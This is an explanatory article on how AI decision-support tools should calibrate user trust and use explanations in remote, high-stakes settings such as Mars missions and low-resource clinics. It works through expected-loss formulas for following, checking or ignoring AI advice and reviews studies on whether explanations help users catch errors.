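# Explanation and trust calibration in AI tools for remote, high-stakes settings

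## What is different about using AI advice far from help?

AI decision support is software that gives a person a diagnosis, a warning or a recommended action and leaves the decision to them. In a well-staffed hospital, a doctor who doubts the output can order another test or ask a colleague. A crew on the way to Mars, a medic on a ship or a health worker in an isolated clinic may have to act before they can do either. The two main ways designers can help these users are explanation, which is whatever the tool shows about why it gave an output, and trust calibration, which means matching a user's trust to the tool's reliability, both overall and case by case.

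### One emergency in orbit, and a similar one near Mars

On 7 January 2026 the NASA astronaut Mike Fincke was eating dinner on the International Space Station when he suddenly could not speak. According to AP's *He suddenly couldn't speak in space*, the episode lasted roughly 20 minutes and he felt no pain. Doctors still do not know the cause. His crewmates saw his distress and called the flight surgeons, the physicians on the ground who look after the crew. In a statement quoted in Scientific American's *NASA identifies which astronaut triggered the unprecedented medical evacuation of the ISS* (2026), Fincke credited the crew's quick response and the surgeons' guidance with stabilising him. He told a press conference on 21 January that the onboard ultrasound machine "came in super handy". NASA wanted imaging that the station did not have, so it brought him and three colleagues home early,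 and they landed eight days after the episode. According to CNN's *An astronaut suddenly couldn't speak in space*, a true emergency evacuation would have taken hours.

The published accounts mention no AI tool, and the crew hardly needed one because they could talk to physicians from the start. A crew near Mars would not have such immediate help. A signal from Mars takes about 22 minutes to reach Earth when the planets are farthest apart, according to Muller, Stratton and colleagues in *Challenges in Communications for Exploration Class Missions*. At that distance, a 20-minute episode would be over before anyone on Earth heard of it, and a reply would take at least another 22 minutes.

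Suppose that a crew member near Mars loses the power of speech and does not recover. The crew medical officer, the astronaut responsible for medical care on board, enters the symptoms into a decision support tool. The tool puts a stroke caused by a blood clot at the top of its list and recommends a drug against clotting. If the tool is right, the drug may save brain tissue. If the cause is a bleed, the drug may kill the patient. Telling the two apart normally takes a brain scan, and the ship has no scanner. The officer can give the drug, withhold it, or wait for Earth while the patient possibly gets worse. (The example is invented and implies nothing about Fincke's own illness.)

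### What makes a setting remote and high-stakes

A setting is remote when expert help arrives too late for a decision, or not at all. It is high-stakes when a wrong decision can kill someone, cause lasting injury or make the mission fail. The officer in the example cannot check the advice, get help in time, or take back a dose once the patient has had it.

Checking AI advice requires a test, measurement, source or second person that can show the advice to be wrong without relying on the tool. Users do not always recognise what counts as an independent check. Okolo, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *It cannot do all of my work*, interviewed 21 community health workers in rural Uttar Pradesh, India. Each worker first watched a short video in which a colleague scans a sick baby with a phone and an AI app diagnoses pneumonia. When asked about a possible misdiagnosis, 12 workers said they would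 run the app again, two or three times. Fifteen expected to recognise a wrong answer from experience, and would then repeat the scan until the app agreed with them. Only one thought that she might miss an error. A second scan can make up for a blurred photograph, but it will not expose a fault in the model behind the app. Counting the baby's breaths by hand might expose such a fault, but one worker looked forward to the app sparing her that count. The app was fictional, so the workers were only predicting what they would do. Workers from outlying villages described doctors they could not reach in time and ambulances that may come too late, so the setting was closer to a remote one than in most research on AI advice.

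Whether help comes in time depends on how soon the condition must be treated and how long a useful answer takes to arrive. The same place can therefore be remote for one decision and well supported for another. A crew near Mars has time to ask Earth about a rash that has been spreading for a week, but not about a blocked airway.

Actions also differ in how easily the user can reverse them, and doing nothing can be as irreversible as acting. A health worker who gives a child the wrong antibiotic may be able to change it two days later if the child is no better. But nobody can withdraw an injected drug, and a ship's crew without resupply cannot replace the last dose if they waste it.

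A setting may have any one of these difficulties without the others. A hospital doctor may be unable to check a tool's risk score but still have a specialist nearby to ask. A ship's engineer may have nobody to ask, but can read a pressure gauge and know within seconds whether the software's warning is right.

Distance is a poor guide to all this. Cypko, Straube and colleagues, in *Digital Health for Space*, a position paper, sort space missions into four levels of medical autonomy and match each level with a setting on Earth:

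| Where the crew is | One-way signal delay | Time to get back to Earth | Comparable setting on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth orbit | 0.03–0.25 seconds | 3–6 hours | Urban hospital or intensive care unit |
| Moon and its vicinity | 1.2–2.6 seconds | 3–5 days | Antarctic station, submarine, remote outpost |
| Mars | 4–24 minutes | 6–9 months, possibly more than a year | Disaster zone or war zone |
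| Deep space | Several hours, or no contact | No return possible | Isolated elderly people in rural regions without specialists |

On this scheme, an astronaut in orbit has about as much medical support as a patient in a city hospital. On the Moon, advice is easier to get than rescue, because a two-second delay still allows a conversation with a surgeon but the patient is days away from an operating theatre. The right-hand column is the judgement of Cypko and colleagues and is only a rough guide, since places of the same type vary a great deal. For example, a polar station with a reliable video link to a hospital has an expert present for most decisions, while a large-city clinic with one junior clinician on duty and no senior colleague to call may have no expert present.

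### Spaceflight

Medical care on the space station is directed from the ground. A flight surgeon in Houston speaks privately with each astronaut every week, guides the crew through procedures as they happen and can call in specialists. Most crew medical officers are not physicians and have about 40 hours of medical training.

NASA's *Earth-Independent Medical Operations (EIMO) Concept of Operations*, presented in January 2025, describes a gradual transfer of care and decision-making from the ground to the crew. The planned medical system would use wearable sensors, tests done at the patient's side, reference databases and readings from the cabin, and would both train and advise the medical officer. Communication delay is one reason for the transfer, but a Mars crew also can't be resupplied or evacuated, and the ship limits the mass, power and data available for medicine.

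NASA's earlier *Exploration Medical Capability Clinical Decision Support System Concept of Operations* (2021) adds that skills fade over a long mission and that the medical officer may fall ill. Someone with less training would then have to treat the officer, relying mainly on the tool for expertise. Sending a physician would only partly solve the problem, because physicians also fall ill and no single doctor covers every specialty.

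The delay affects some decisions far more than others. Muller and colleagues estimated how long different kinds of medical data would take to send from Mars if medical data had a tenth of the link's capacity. With today's radio technology and no compression, an image of a heart tracing would take less than a second and a still ultrasound image 24 seconds. A detailed scan of the eye would take more than four and a half hours, and an hour of high-definition video about ten hours. The signal's 22-minute travel time is additional. Specialists on Earth then have to study the material, and their answer returns over a slower channel. A clinical decision that takes minutes on the station could take hours. The file sizes are estimates and the mission database behind them is still under development, so the order of magnitude matters more than the exact times.

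As a result, when a condition develops over days, the crew can send a heart tracing or an ultrasound image to Earth and wait for a considered opinion, but when it develops over minutes, the crew decides and people on Earth review the decision afterwards. Live guidance, such as a surgeon telling the officer where to move the ultrasound probe, no longer works, and onboard software is supposed to fill this gap.

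AI medical software for space crews is at an early stage. In May 2026, NASA reported on a proof of concept, the Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant, that combined a hand-held ultrasound device with AI guidance during a simulated mission. NASA developed it with Google, Microsoft and the health-technology company Ejenta. Google and NASA are also working on a robot that would fetch and position equipment. TechRadar's *Google is building NASA a robot doctor* describes the robot as experimental, with diagnosis and treatment decisions left under human supervision. A successful demonstration on Earth is encouraging about the engineering, but it is weak evidence of how a tired crew, months from home, would respond to wrong advice.

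### Primary care with few physicians

Many more people face a version of this problem in ordinary clinics. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial in Kenya by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians for every 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. In Kenya, as in many other countries, the person who examines the patient and chooses the treatment is often a clinical officer, a mid-level practitioner with a three-year diploma. Clinical officers frequently make complex decisions without access to a senior colleague. Building more clinics would not solve this by itself, because in low- and middle-income countries 60% of deaths from conditions that health care can treat occur among people who had already reached the health system.

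The trial took place between April and July 2025 in 16 clinics run by Penda Health, a private network in Nairobi and neighbouring Kiambu. A tool built on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o read what the clinical officer typed into the patient's record and gave unprompted advice. The clinics are remote only in that many clinical officers like these lack an experienced person to consult during a visit, which typically lasted 11 minutes in this trial. They are urban and keep electronic records, and the network audits its clinicians and gives them regular feedback. Officers could also order a malaria test, an independent check on at least one common diagnosis.

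Community health workers have less training and usually less equipment. Most are women, and programmes recruit them from the communities they serve and give them basic medical instruction. They go door to door, offer advice and simple services, and refer patients to public clinics. The 21 women whom Okolo and colleagues interviewed in 2020 had done the job for 12 years on average. Thirteen had a high-school education and four had left after middle school. None used a computer, and four had no smartphone.

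When to refer a patient is an important decision for these workers. Ten of the 21 said that if the app failed while a child was seriously ill, they would stop trying to fix it and take the child to hospital. That is a sound fallback where the hospital is within reach. But the workers also valued the app because it might save families the journey and the fare. If a family stays at home because of a wrong answer, a doctor has no chance to catch the mistake.

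### Trust, reliance and explanation

Trust is the user's belief that the tool will serve them well when the outcome is uncertain. Seventeen of the 21 health workers expressed trust when they said they would believe the app. Reliance is acting on the tool's output, as when a health worker gives antibiotics because the app reported pneumonia. Either can occur without the other; for example, a medic with no other source of advice may follow a tool he distrusts.

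Trust is well calibrated when it matches the tool's performance. For example, a worker might learn that the app is dependable for two-year-olds but poor for newborns, and trust it accordingly. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, as when the app misses a pneumonia and the worker sends the child home untreated. Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice, as when a clinical officer who has seen many trivial alerts dismisses one that correctly warns of a dangerous dose.

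Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own observations. Six of the health workers said they would accept the app's diagnosis if it contradicted theirs, and one explained that she might have diagnosed the child wrongly. She may well have, but it would be automation bias to assume so every time, regardless of what she had seen and counted.

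The idea that designers should aim for appropriate reliance, not just more trust, goes back to a 2004 review by John Lee and Katrina See, *Trust in Automation: Designing for Appropriate Reliance*. Reliance is appropriate when the user follows advice that is right and rejects advice that is wrong. Lee and See argued that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex, or a situation too unexpected, for the user to understand the system fully. People using AI advice far from help are normally in that position. Lee and See also distinguished between trust that matches a system's capability and trust that changes as that capability varies. For example, a user may know that a tool is right nine times in ten but be unable to tell which cases it gets wrong.

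Explanations are one attempt to supply that missing knowledge, and they take several forms. A written reason gives an argument for the advice, such as that fast breathing and a chest drawn inwards suggest pneumonia. Supporting evidence points the user to a guideline or study, which she can read if she has a copy. A display of influential inputs marks the measurements or parts of an image that most affected the output. Similar cases show earlier patients who resembled this one and what turned out to be wrong with them. A contrastive explanation describes what would have changed the advice, for instance that the app would have recommended home care if the child had been breathing more slowly. Many tools also display a probability beside the explanation, which indicates how likely the output is to be right but not why the tool produced it.

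## When should a user follow advice that cannot be checked?

The medical officer near Mars cannot check whether the tool is right about this patient. But the officer may know roughly how often the tool is right, how often an officer is right without it, and how much harm each kind of mistake does. With those figures, the officer can choose the option with the smallest expected loss, which is the average harm over many similar cases.

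### Follow or ignore

Let p be the chance that the advice is right, and q the user's unaided accuracy, which is how often the user would be right without the tool. Let A be the loss from following wrong advice, and H the loss from acting on a wrong plan of one's own. The losses can be in any unit that covers both, such as days of serious illness, and a right decision costs nothing. A user who always follows the advice loses (1 − p)A per case on average, and a user who always ignores it loses (1 − q)H. Following is better when:

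(1 − p)A < (1 − q)H

Suppose the tool is right in 90% of such cases and the officer in 70%, and either kind of mistake does 100 units of harm. Following the advice then does 10 units of harm on average and ignoring it does 30, so the officer should follow the advice even without being able to check it.

The answer can change if the recommended action is irreversible. Suppose a wrong dose does 400 units of harm, because it may kill a patient who is bleeding, while the officer's own plan is supportive care that the crew can change later. The expected harm is 40 from following the advice and 30 from ignoring it, so the officer should ignore it even though the tool is right more often. The officer errs three times as often as the tool, so the two options are equal when wrong advice does three times as much harm as the officer's own mistake, at A = 300. If the officer's own plan were also to inject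 an irreversible drug, H would rise to 400 too, and following the advice would again be better, with an expected harm of 40 against 120.

Working a case out alone also takes effort, which is a reason to follow the advice. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) includes that effort in a similar rule, with the same penalty for every mistake. Under this rule, a user who is right 70% of the time should accept advice that is right only 60% of the time if the effort of working alone offsets a tenth of the benefit of being right rather than wrong.

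Because users are surer of some cases than of others, *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) derives a cutoff under which users should follow the AI whenever their confidence in their own answer is lower than the AI's accuracy. With equal losses, the officer should override the tool only when more than 90% sure. With A = 400, being more than 60% sure is enough. The cutoff works only if the user's confidence is realistic, and outside pressure can shift it. If an evaluator penalises visible reliance on AI, workers will keep some answers that are less likely to be right than the AI's.

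Whether to follow such advice also depends on how difficult the case is. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared physicians with an AI system called Doctorina on 150 primary-care cases. On the simplest cases, the physicians' first diagnosis matched the reference diagnosis 63.9% of the time and Doctorina's matched 83.5% of the time. On the most complex cases, the rates were 36.7% and 80.0%. The most complex group had only 15 cases, and the study compared separate answers, so it doesn't show what physicians would do with the advice. If the pattern holds, though, users have the most to gain from following the advice on complex cases, which are also the ones that feel least safe to hand over.

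### What a check is worth

An independent check costs k, in time, supplies or risk to the patient, and catches a share s of the wrong advice. (An explanation can lower k, for instance by pointing to the one measurement that would settle the question.) When the check catches an error, the user falls back on their own plan. The user then avoids the loss A but takes on the average loss of that plan, (1 − q)H. Where following is the default, the check therefore pays when:

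(1 − p)s[A − (1 − q)H] > k

If the check catches 60% of wrong advice and both losses are 100, it is worth at most 4.2. With A = 400 the formula gives 22.2, but this overstates the benefit, because an officer without a check would ignore the advice and use the unaided plan, which has an expected loss of 30. Using the tool with the check has an expected loss of 17.8, before counting any loss from doing the check itself. The officer should therefore use the tool if checking adds less than 12.2, and otherwise work alone.

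| Loss from wrong advice (A) | Follow unchecked | Own plan | Follow with a free check | Most the check is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 30 | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| 300 | 30 | 30 | 13.8 | 16.2 |
| 400 | 40 | 30 | 17.8 | 12.2 |
| 705 | 70.5 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

The check is worth most at the turning point, where the officer has no reason to prefer either option. Beyond A = 705, even a free check is not enough to justify following the advice, because it still lets 40% of the wrong advice through. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, found a similar middle range for medical tests. A doctor should test only when the probability of disease lies between two thresholds, treat without testing above them, and withhold treatment without testing below them. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) derives a comparable range of stakes for AI agents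 deciding whether to verify something before acting on it.

The formula assumes that the check never rejects right advice. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, counted false alarms as well as misses when they compared people with automation, and false alarms matter in the officer's case too. Suppose the check wrongly rejects one in ten pieces of right advice. Because 90% of the advice is right, the officer would abandon good advice in 9% of all cases, losing an average of 30 each time, or 2.7 per case overall. With equal losses, this reduces the value of the check from 4.2 to 1.5. The value falls to zero at a false-alarm rate of about 16%.

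In practice s may be very low, especially if the only check is the user's own judgement. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, estimated it for one clinician who diagnosed 38 cases in a chest X-ray dataset. An answer counted as right only if it matched expert labels on all 14 conditions. The clinician was right in 44.7% of cases alone, the AI in 36.8%, and the clinician with the AI in 39.5%. They inferred that the clinician had caught 9.3% of the AI's errors. On those figures the clinician should have worked alone, although using the AI cut the time per case by about a third. The clinician with the AI got only one more case right than the AI alone, so the figures illustrate the method but are weak evidence about clinicians in general.

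Advice can also lead users to check less. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models a rational user who can gather more information after seeing the AI's output. In some conditions, the user gathers less than they would have without the AI and makes worse decisions as a result. This is sensible for the user, who saves effort, but in medicine the worse decisions harm the patient.

### Average accuracy and the single case

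Advice that a user cannot check can still be worth following if the tool is accurate enough and its mistakes are not too harmful. However, the user cannot tell from the tool's average accuracy which advice is wrong.

Trying to pick out the bad advice can make a user less accurate. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (Lehner, Mullin and Cohen, 2013, written in the late 1980s) considers a user who is right 60% of the time alone and has a tool that is right 70% of the time. The user considers each recommendation, cannot tell good from bad, and accepts half of them. Rejecting a recommendation leaves less time to solve the problem, so the user's own accuracy then drops to 40%. Overall, the user is right 55% of the time, compared with 60% when ignoring the tool. A user who accepts 70% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice is right 66% of the time, which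 is still below the 70% from always following the tool.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a compatible result. It compares taking AI advice with a procedure in which a person and an AI decide separately and a second person settles disagreements. When the AI is more accurate than the people, readily accepting its advice can be the better method, even for users who are poor at spotting errors. In the officer's case, if the second person is a crew member who is also right 70% of the time and errors are independent, the procedure would be right about 87% of the time on a yes-or-no question, compared with 90% for the tool alone.

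Experts also find wrong advice hard to spot. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists mammograms with AI ratings and made 12 of the 40 ratings deliberately wrong. The wrong ratings reduced the share of correct readings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. These were specialists reading a familiar kind of image, so a medical officer with 40 hours of training would probably do no better. The experiment also casts doubt on the formula's fallback, because a user who has seen wrong advice may no longer have an unaided plan to return to.

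### When user and tool make the same mistakes

The calculation so far assumes that q is the same whether or not the advice is right, but cases that are hard for the tool are often hard for the user too. Suppose the officer is right 70% of the time overall, but only 20% of the time when the tool is wrong. The choice between following and ignoring the advice does not change, because it depends only on the averages. But when the losses are equal, the value of the check falls from 4.2 to 1.2, because the officer's own plan is usually wrong when the tool is. If the officer were always wrong in those cases, catching the tool's errors would only replace one wrong plan with another.

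*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that whether an AI second reader makes diagnosis safer depends on the overlap between its errors and the physician's. In eight of the 150 cases in the primary-care comparison, all five AI systems gave a wrong first diagnosis, and in seven of those eight, every recorded physician response was also wrong.

A ship with no second doctor could use a second AI model as a check. In the same study, at least one of the general language models was right in 19 of the 27 cases that Doctorina missed, but the user would still have to know which model to believe. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) measured how far errors coincide, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Two AI models scored 0.60 and a human–AI pair scored 0.41. The questions were about AI safety and the human answers came from groups of three, so the figures may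 not apply to medicine, but they suggest that a second person is a better check than a second model.

Overlap also makes agreement less informative than it seems. The tool in the Kenyan trial read what the clinical officer had typed. If the officer overlooked a stiff neck, the tool could not take it into account, and its agreement with the officer's diagnosis would add little. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models users who treat such agreement as independent evidence. When the overlap is moderate, a weak tool can leave these users worse off than no tool, because they count the same evidence twice. Lehner and colleagues had already questioned designing decision aids to mimic human experts, since an aid that reasons like its user will tend to share the user's mistakes.

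### Waiting for help

The officer can also wait for advice from experts on Earth, but the patient may get worse in the meantime and the experts may be wrong. If D is the loss from the delay and e is the experts' accuracy, the expected loss from waiting is D + (1 − e)A, assuming that the experts' wrong advice does as much harm as the tool's. Suppose the experts are right 95% of the time. With A = 100, the expected loss from waiting is D + 5, and waiting is better than following the tool only if D is less than 5. With A = 400, the expected loss is D + 20, and waiting is better than the officer's own plan if D is less than 10. So an irreversible action justifies a longer wait. But if the ship also carries a check that adds 5 to the loss, using the tool with that check has an expected loss of 22.8, and waiting is better only if D is less than 2.8.

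*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) studies a similar choice for AI reasoning systems, which can accept an answer, reject it or request a stronger check. For a crew, however, the loss from waiting for the stronger check depends on the patient. For the slowly spreading rash, D is close to zero, but for a suspected stroke the reply may come too late to save brain tissue. If the radio link fails, the officer faces the same decision with a sicker patient. Sending the question at once and starting whatever care is safe under either diagnosis reduces this loss. For a community health worker, waiting may mean taking the child to hospital, and D then includes the fare and the hours before treatment.

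### Who can know p and q?

One objection is that nobody in an emergency knows these numbers. Most of the health workers in Uttar Pradesh expected to spot the app's mistakes, and professionals also misjudge what a tool can add. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists diagnose past chest X-ray cases with and without AI predictions. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. They gave the AI too little weight and treated its predictions as independent of their own reading of the same image. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found that people held on to their first assessment even though the AI was often more accurate. Huang and colleagues show that the opposite error is also possible, because users who overestimate a tool will hand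 over decisions they should have kept.

Even a perfectly rational user struggles when the tool's quality is unknown. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, examined when such a user is certain to benefit from a tool that is at least somewhat informative. If the tool's errors are unrelated or opposite to the user's, giving the tool a small weight always helps. If the errors tend to coincide, the user is certain to benefit only when the tool is good enough, and the user's own estimate poor enough, to outweigh the overlap. When they compared human forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models, the errors had a correlation of 0.963 on one set of questions and 0.216 on another. On the first set, cautiously combining human and model forecasts was no better than using a well-adjusted human forecast alone.

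Designers can answer this objection by estimating p and q before anyone needs the tool, testing the tool on cases like those it will be used for and testing users without it. They don't need exact values. When the losses are equal, following the tool is the better default if it is right more than 70% of the time, so an estimate of 90% leaves plenty of room for error. When A = 400, the tool would have to be right more than 92.5% of the time. An estimate of 90% falls short of that, so designers should instead build in a warning not to give the drug until the officer has made a specific check.

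Two studies go further and let software decide what role the person and the AI should play in each case. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best arrangement for the radiologists they studied would assign most cases to a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist assisted by AI. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) proposes an advisor that offers a recommendation only when it estimates that the recommendation would improve on the user's own decision.

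Such defaults depend on who is using the tool. If the medical officer is the patient, a crewmate with less training takes over and might be right only 40% of the time. The crewmate's own plan then has an average loss of 60, while following the irreversible advice still has an average loss of 40. A warning to ignore the tool would be correct for the officer but would lead the crewmate to the worse choice.

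## When do explanations help people catch wrong advice?

People often become more willing to follow a tool's advice when the tool explains it, whether the advice is right or wrong. An explanation helps users catch mistakes if it makes them reject wrong advice more often than right advice. Few explanations have done this in experiments, and most of those that did let users check the answer themselves.

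An experiment that measures only accuracy can count an explanation as a success when it makes people accept more advice, even if expected harm rises. Suppose again that the tool is right in 90% of cases and the medical officer alone in 70%. The officer accepts 80% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice, and otherwise follows their own plan. The officer is then right in 87.4% of cases. An explanation that raises both acceptance rates by ten percentage points increases this to 89.4%, even though the officer catches fewer of the tool's mistakes. But if each piece of wrong advice the officer accepts does 400 units of harm and each of the officer's own mistakes does 100, the expected harm per case rises from 30.6 to 31.6 units.

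### Explanations that persuade

By 2020, many experiments had reported that people decide better when an AI explains its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that in the experiments they reviewed, the AI alone did better than people using it, so participants could have improved just by following its advice more often. They chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 online workers and ended up with about 100 in each condition. Some workers judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, and others answered 20 logic questions from a law-school admission test.

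On the beer reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time and unaided workers 82%. Workers who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words that had most influenced its answer. Explanations did not significantly change overall accuracy on any of the three tasks, because two effects cancelled out. On both the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations made workers more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong. For the logic questions, one of the researchers wrote a short supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones, so the reasons given for wrong answers sounded as good as those for right ones.

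On the book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong, possibly because people could easily spot most of its mistakes. Bansal and colleagues also tried showing the case for the second-best answer whenever the AI was less confident. Workers then agreed with the AI less often on those items, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Doubting an answer doesn't help much if the user cannot find a better one. The study's conditions were also very different from those in a remote setting. The tasks needed no expertise, and workers on the reviews learned after each answer whether they had been right, which a medic at a polar station may never find out.

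Biased AI can also mislead clinicians, even when they see explanations. In a 2023 JAMA study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Each clinician worked through nine written cases, with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. In six of them, an AI model rated the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models, for example by training one to predict pneumonia in patients aged 80 or older. About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap, which marks the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the rating. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the heatmaps for the biased models highlighted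 irrelevant features such as low bone density.

The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. With a standard model, their accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 if they also saw heatmaps. With a biased model, it fell by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with heatmaps, mainly because they diagnosed conditions that the patients did not have. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice the biased model's obvious flaws and disregard its ratings. The clinicians were answering an online survey, with laboratory results and X-rays available and no deteriorating patient to treat. A ship's medic would usually have less evidence and less time, so there is little reason to expect the medic to do better.

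Other research on clinicians has similar findings, although much of it measures trust instead of decisions. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten studies. Explanations increased trust in five, had no significant effect in three, and raised or lowered it in two, depending on the explanation. In one of these last two studies, 41 physicians and pharmacists were more inclined to accept AI recommendations on chemotherapy that came with an explanation, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations. In interviews for the other study, some clinicians skipped explanations that seemed long or redundant, and some used them only to confirm what they already thought.

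Sometimes an explanation adds almost nothing to the advice. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Working alone, they were right 82.5% of the time. This rose to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced that prediction. The difference between seeing the prediction alone and seeing it with the explanation was not statistically significant.

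Favourable results need to be checked against the cases the researchers included. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but all the advice in the study was correct, so participants had no wrong advice to catch. The benefit may have come entirely from participants accepting the advice more often.

### Can the user verify the answer?

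*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the user check whether the answer is correct. In its main example, an AI says that a maze has a route to the exit. Without an explanation, the user has to believe the AI, ignore it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the route, the user can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. As with many problems in mathematics, finding a solution takes a long search, but checking one only requires following it.

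An AI whose answers are easy to verify can be useful even if it is usually wrong. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations always let people tell whether it is right. A person who is right 80% of the time alone would accept the AI's correct answers, solve the rest unaided and be right 82% of the time. Someone who is right 50% of the time alone would reach 55%.

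Most explanations do not work like the drawn route. A list of influential inputs describes how the AI reached its answer, and a user can find that process sensible even when the answer is wrong. In one of their examples, an AI calls a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, but the reviewer goes on to say that the film was terrible. A tool can also give a bad reason for a right answer. A user who spots the bad reason may reject the answer, and even one who doesn't reject it still has to solve the problem from scratch.

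Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments to support their argument. In 21, the explanation did not let people verify the AI's advice, and people with the AI did no better than the person or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate. In five, the explanation did allow verification, and people with the AI did better than either alone. In the other three, which include two of the tasks from Bansal and colleagues, people with the AI did better than either alone even without explanations. The split is striking, but it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves when they already knew the results. The results also come from different tasks, and the verifiable ones, such as trivia questions and mazes, may have suited people for other reasons.

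Verification often works in only one direction. If a drawn route crosses a wall, that route is wrong, but another may exist. Verification can also depend on the user's question. A drawn route to one exit doesn't show which of three exits is nearest, but the shortest routes to all three would. Similarly, a list of reasons for one diagnosis does not show that the alternatives are less likely.

### Is checking worth the effort?

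Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh effort against what they stand to gain when deciding whether to do a task themselves, check the AI's answer or simply accept it. On this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance when it makes checking much easier than doing the task. If reading the explanation takes about as much effort as solving the problem, many people will accept the AI's answer without checking it.

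They tested this in five experiments with 731 participants recruited online. In the first four, participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right about 80% of the time. In some conditions, the AI also showed its route, either as a highlighted line on the maze or as a list of moves such as "left, up, right". Whenever the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of wrong suggestions that participants accepted.

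| Maze | Condition with more over-reliance | Condition with less | Estimated difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (10 × 10 squares) | Answer only | Highlighted route | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| Medium (25 × 25) | Answer only | Highlighted route | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| Hard (50 × 50) | Answer only | Highlighted route | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| Hard | Written route | Highlighted route | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
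| Hard | Bonus of 1 cent per correct maze | Bonus of 50 cents | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |

The differences are coefficients from a statistical model, not percentage points. In the first two rows, the interval includes zero, so the experiment did not establish a difference. The highlighted route clearly reduced over-reliance only in the hardest mazes, where it saved the most work. Over-reliance also fell when participants had more money at stake. In a small exploratory experiment, the AI's route changed colour after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

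The written routes contained everything participants needed to verify the answer. They could have traced each move and found the wall, yet written routes left over-reliance about as high as no explanation at all. Verification therefore has to be easy, not just possible. Fok and Weld allow for this by treating verifiability as a matter of degree that depends partly on presentation. The two accounts agree on most cases but suggest different remedies. When users could check but don't bother, designers can make the explanation easier to read or the consequences of a mistake clearer, but neither change will help if the explanation contains nothing that would reveal an error.

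The mazes were a favourable test for explanations because their answers were easier to check than a medical diagnosis usually is. Everyone knows what a wall is, the whole problem was on the screen, and each wrong answer had a visible flaw. To isolate the effect of effort, Vasconcelos and colleagues chose a task that required no specialist knowledge.

### A user with nothing to check against

Both accounts predict that explanations will help least when the user lacks the knowledge and instruments to check the advice. To follow a drawn route, a person must know which moves are legal. A briefly trained medical officer may not know which combinations of symptoms rule out a diagnosis, and some diagnoses depend on a test that the ship cannot perform. In the formula for the value of a check, the explanation then neither reduces the effort of checking nor raises the share of wrong advice caught.

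Higher stakes would not solve this. The officer is surely more motivated than someone working for a 50-cent bonus, and may study the explanation for as long as the patient's condition allows. But if the explanation fits both a clot and a bleed, the officer cannot determine from it which one the patient has, however carefully they study it. The effort may even make the officer more confident without improving the decision.

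The forms of explanation introduced earlier can be applied to two invented cases, a child who may have pneumonia and the crewmate who may have had a stroke:

| What the tool shows | Health worker with the child | Medical officer with the crewmate |
|---|---|---|
| Written reason | "The child is breathing fast." She can count the breaths. | "Speech was lost suddenly." This fits both a clot and a bleed. |
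| Supporting evidence | A guideline on fast breathing, which she can compare with her count. | A guideline confirms that the drug suits a clot, but not that this is a clot. |
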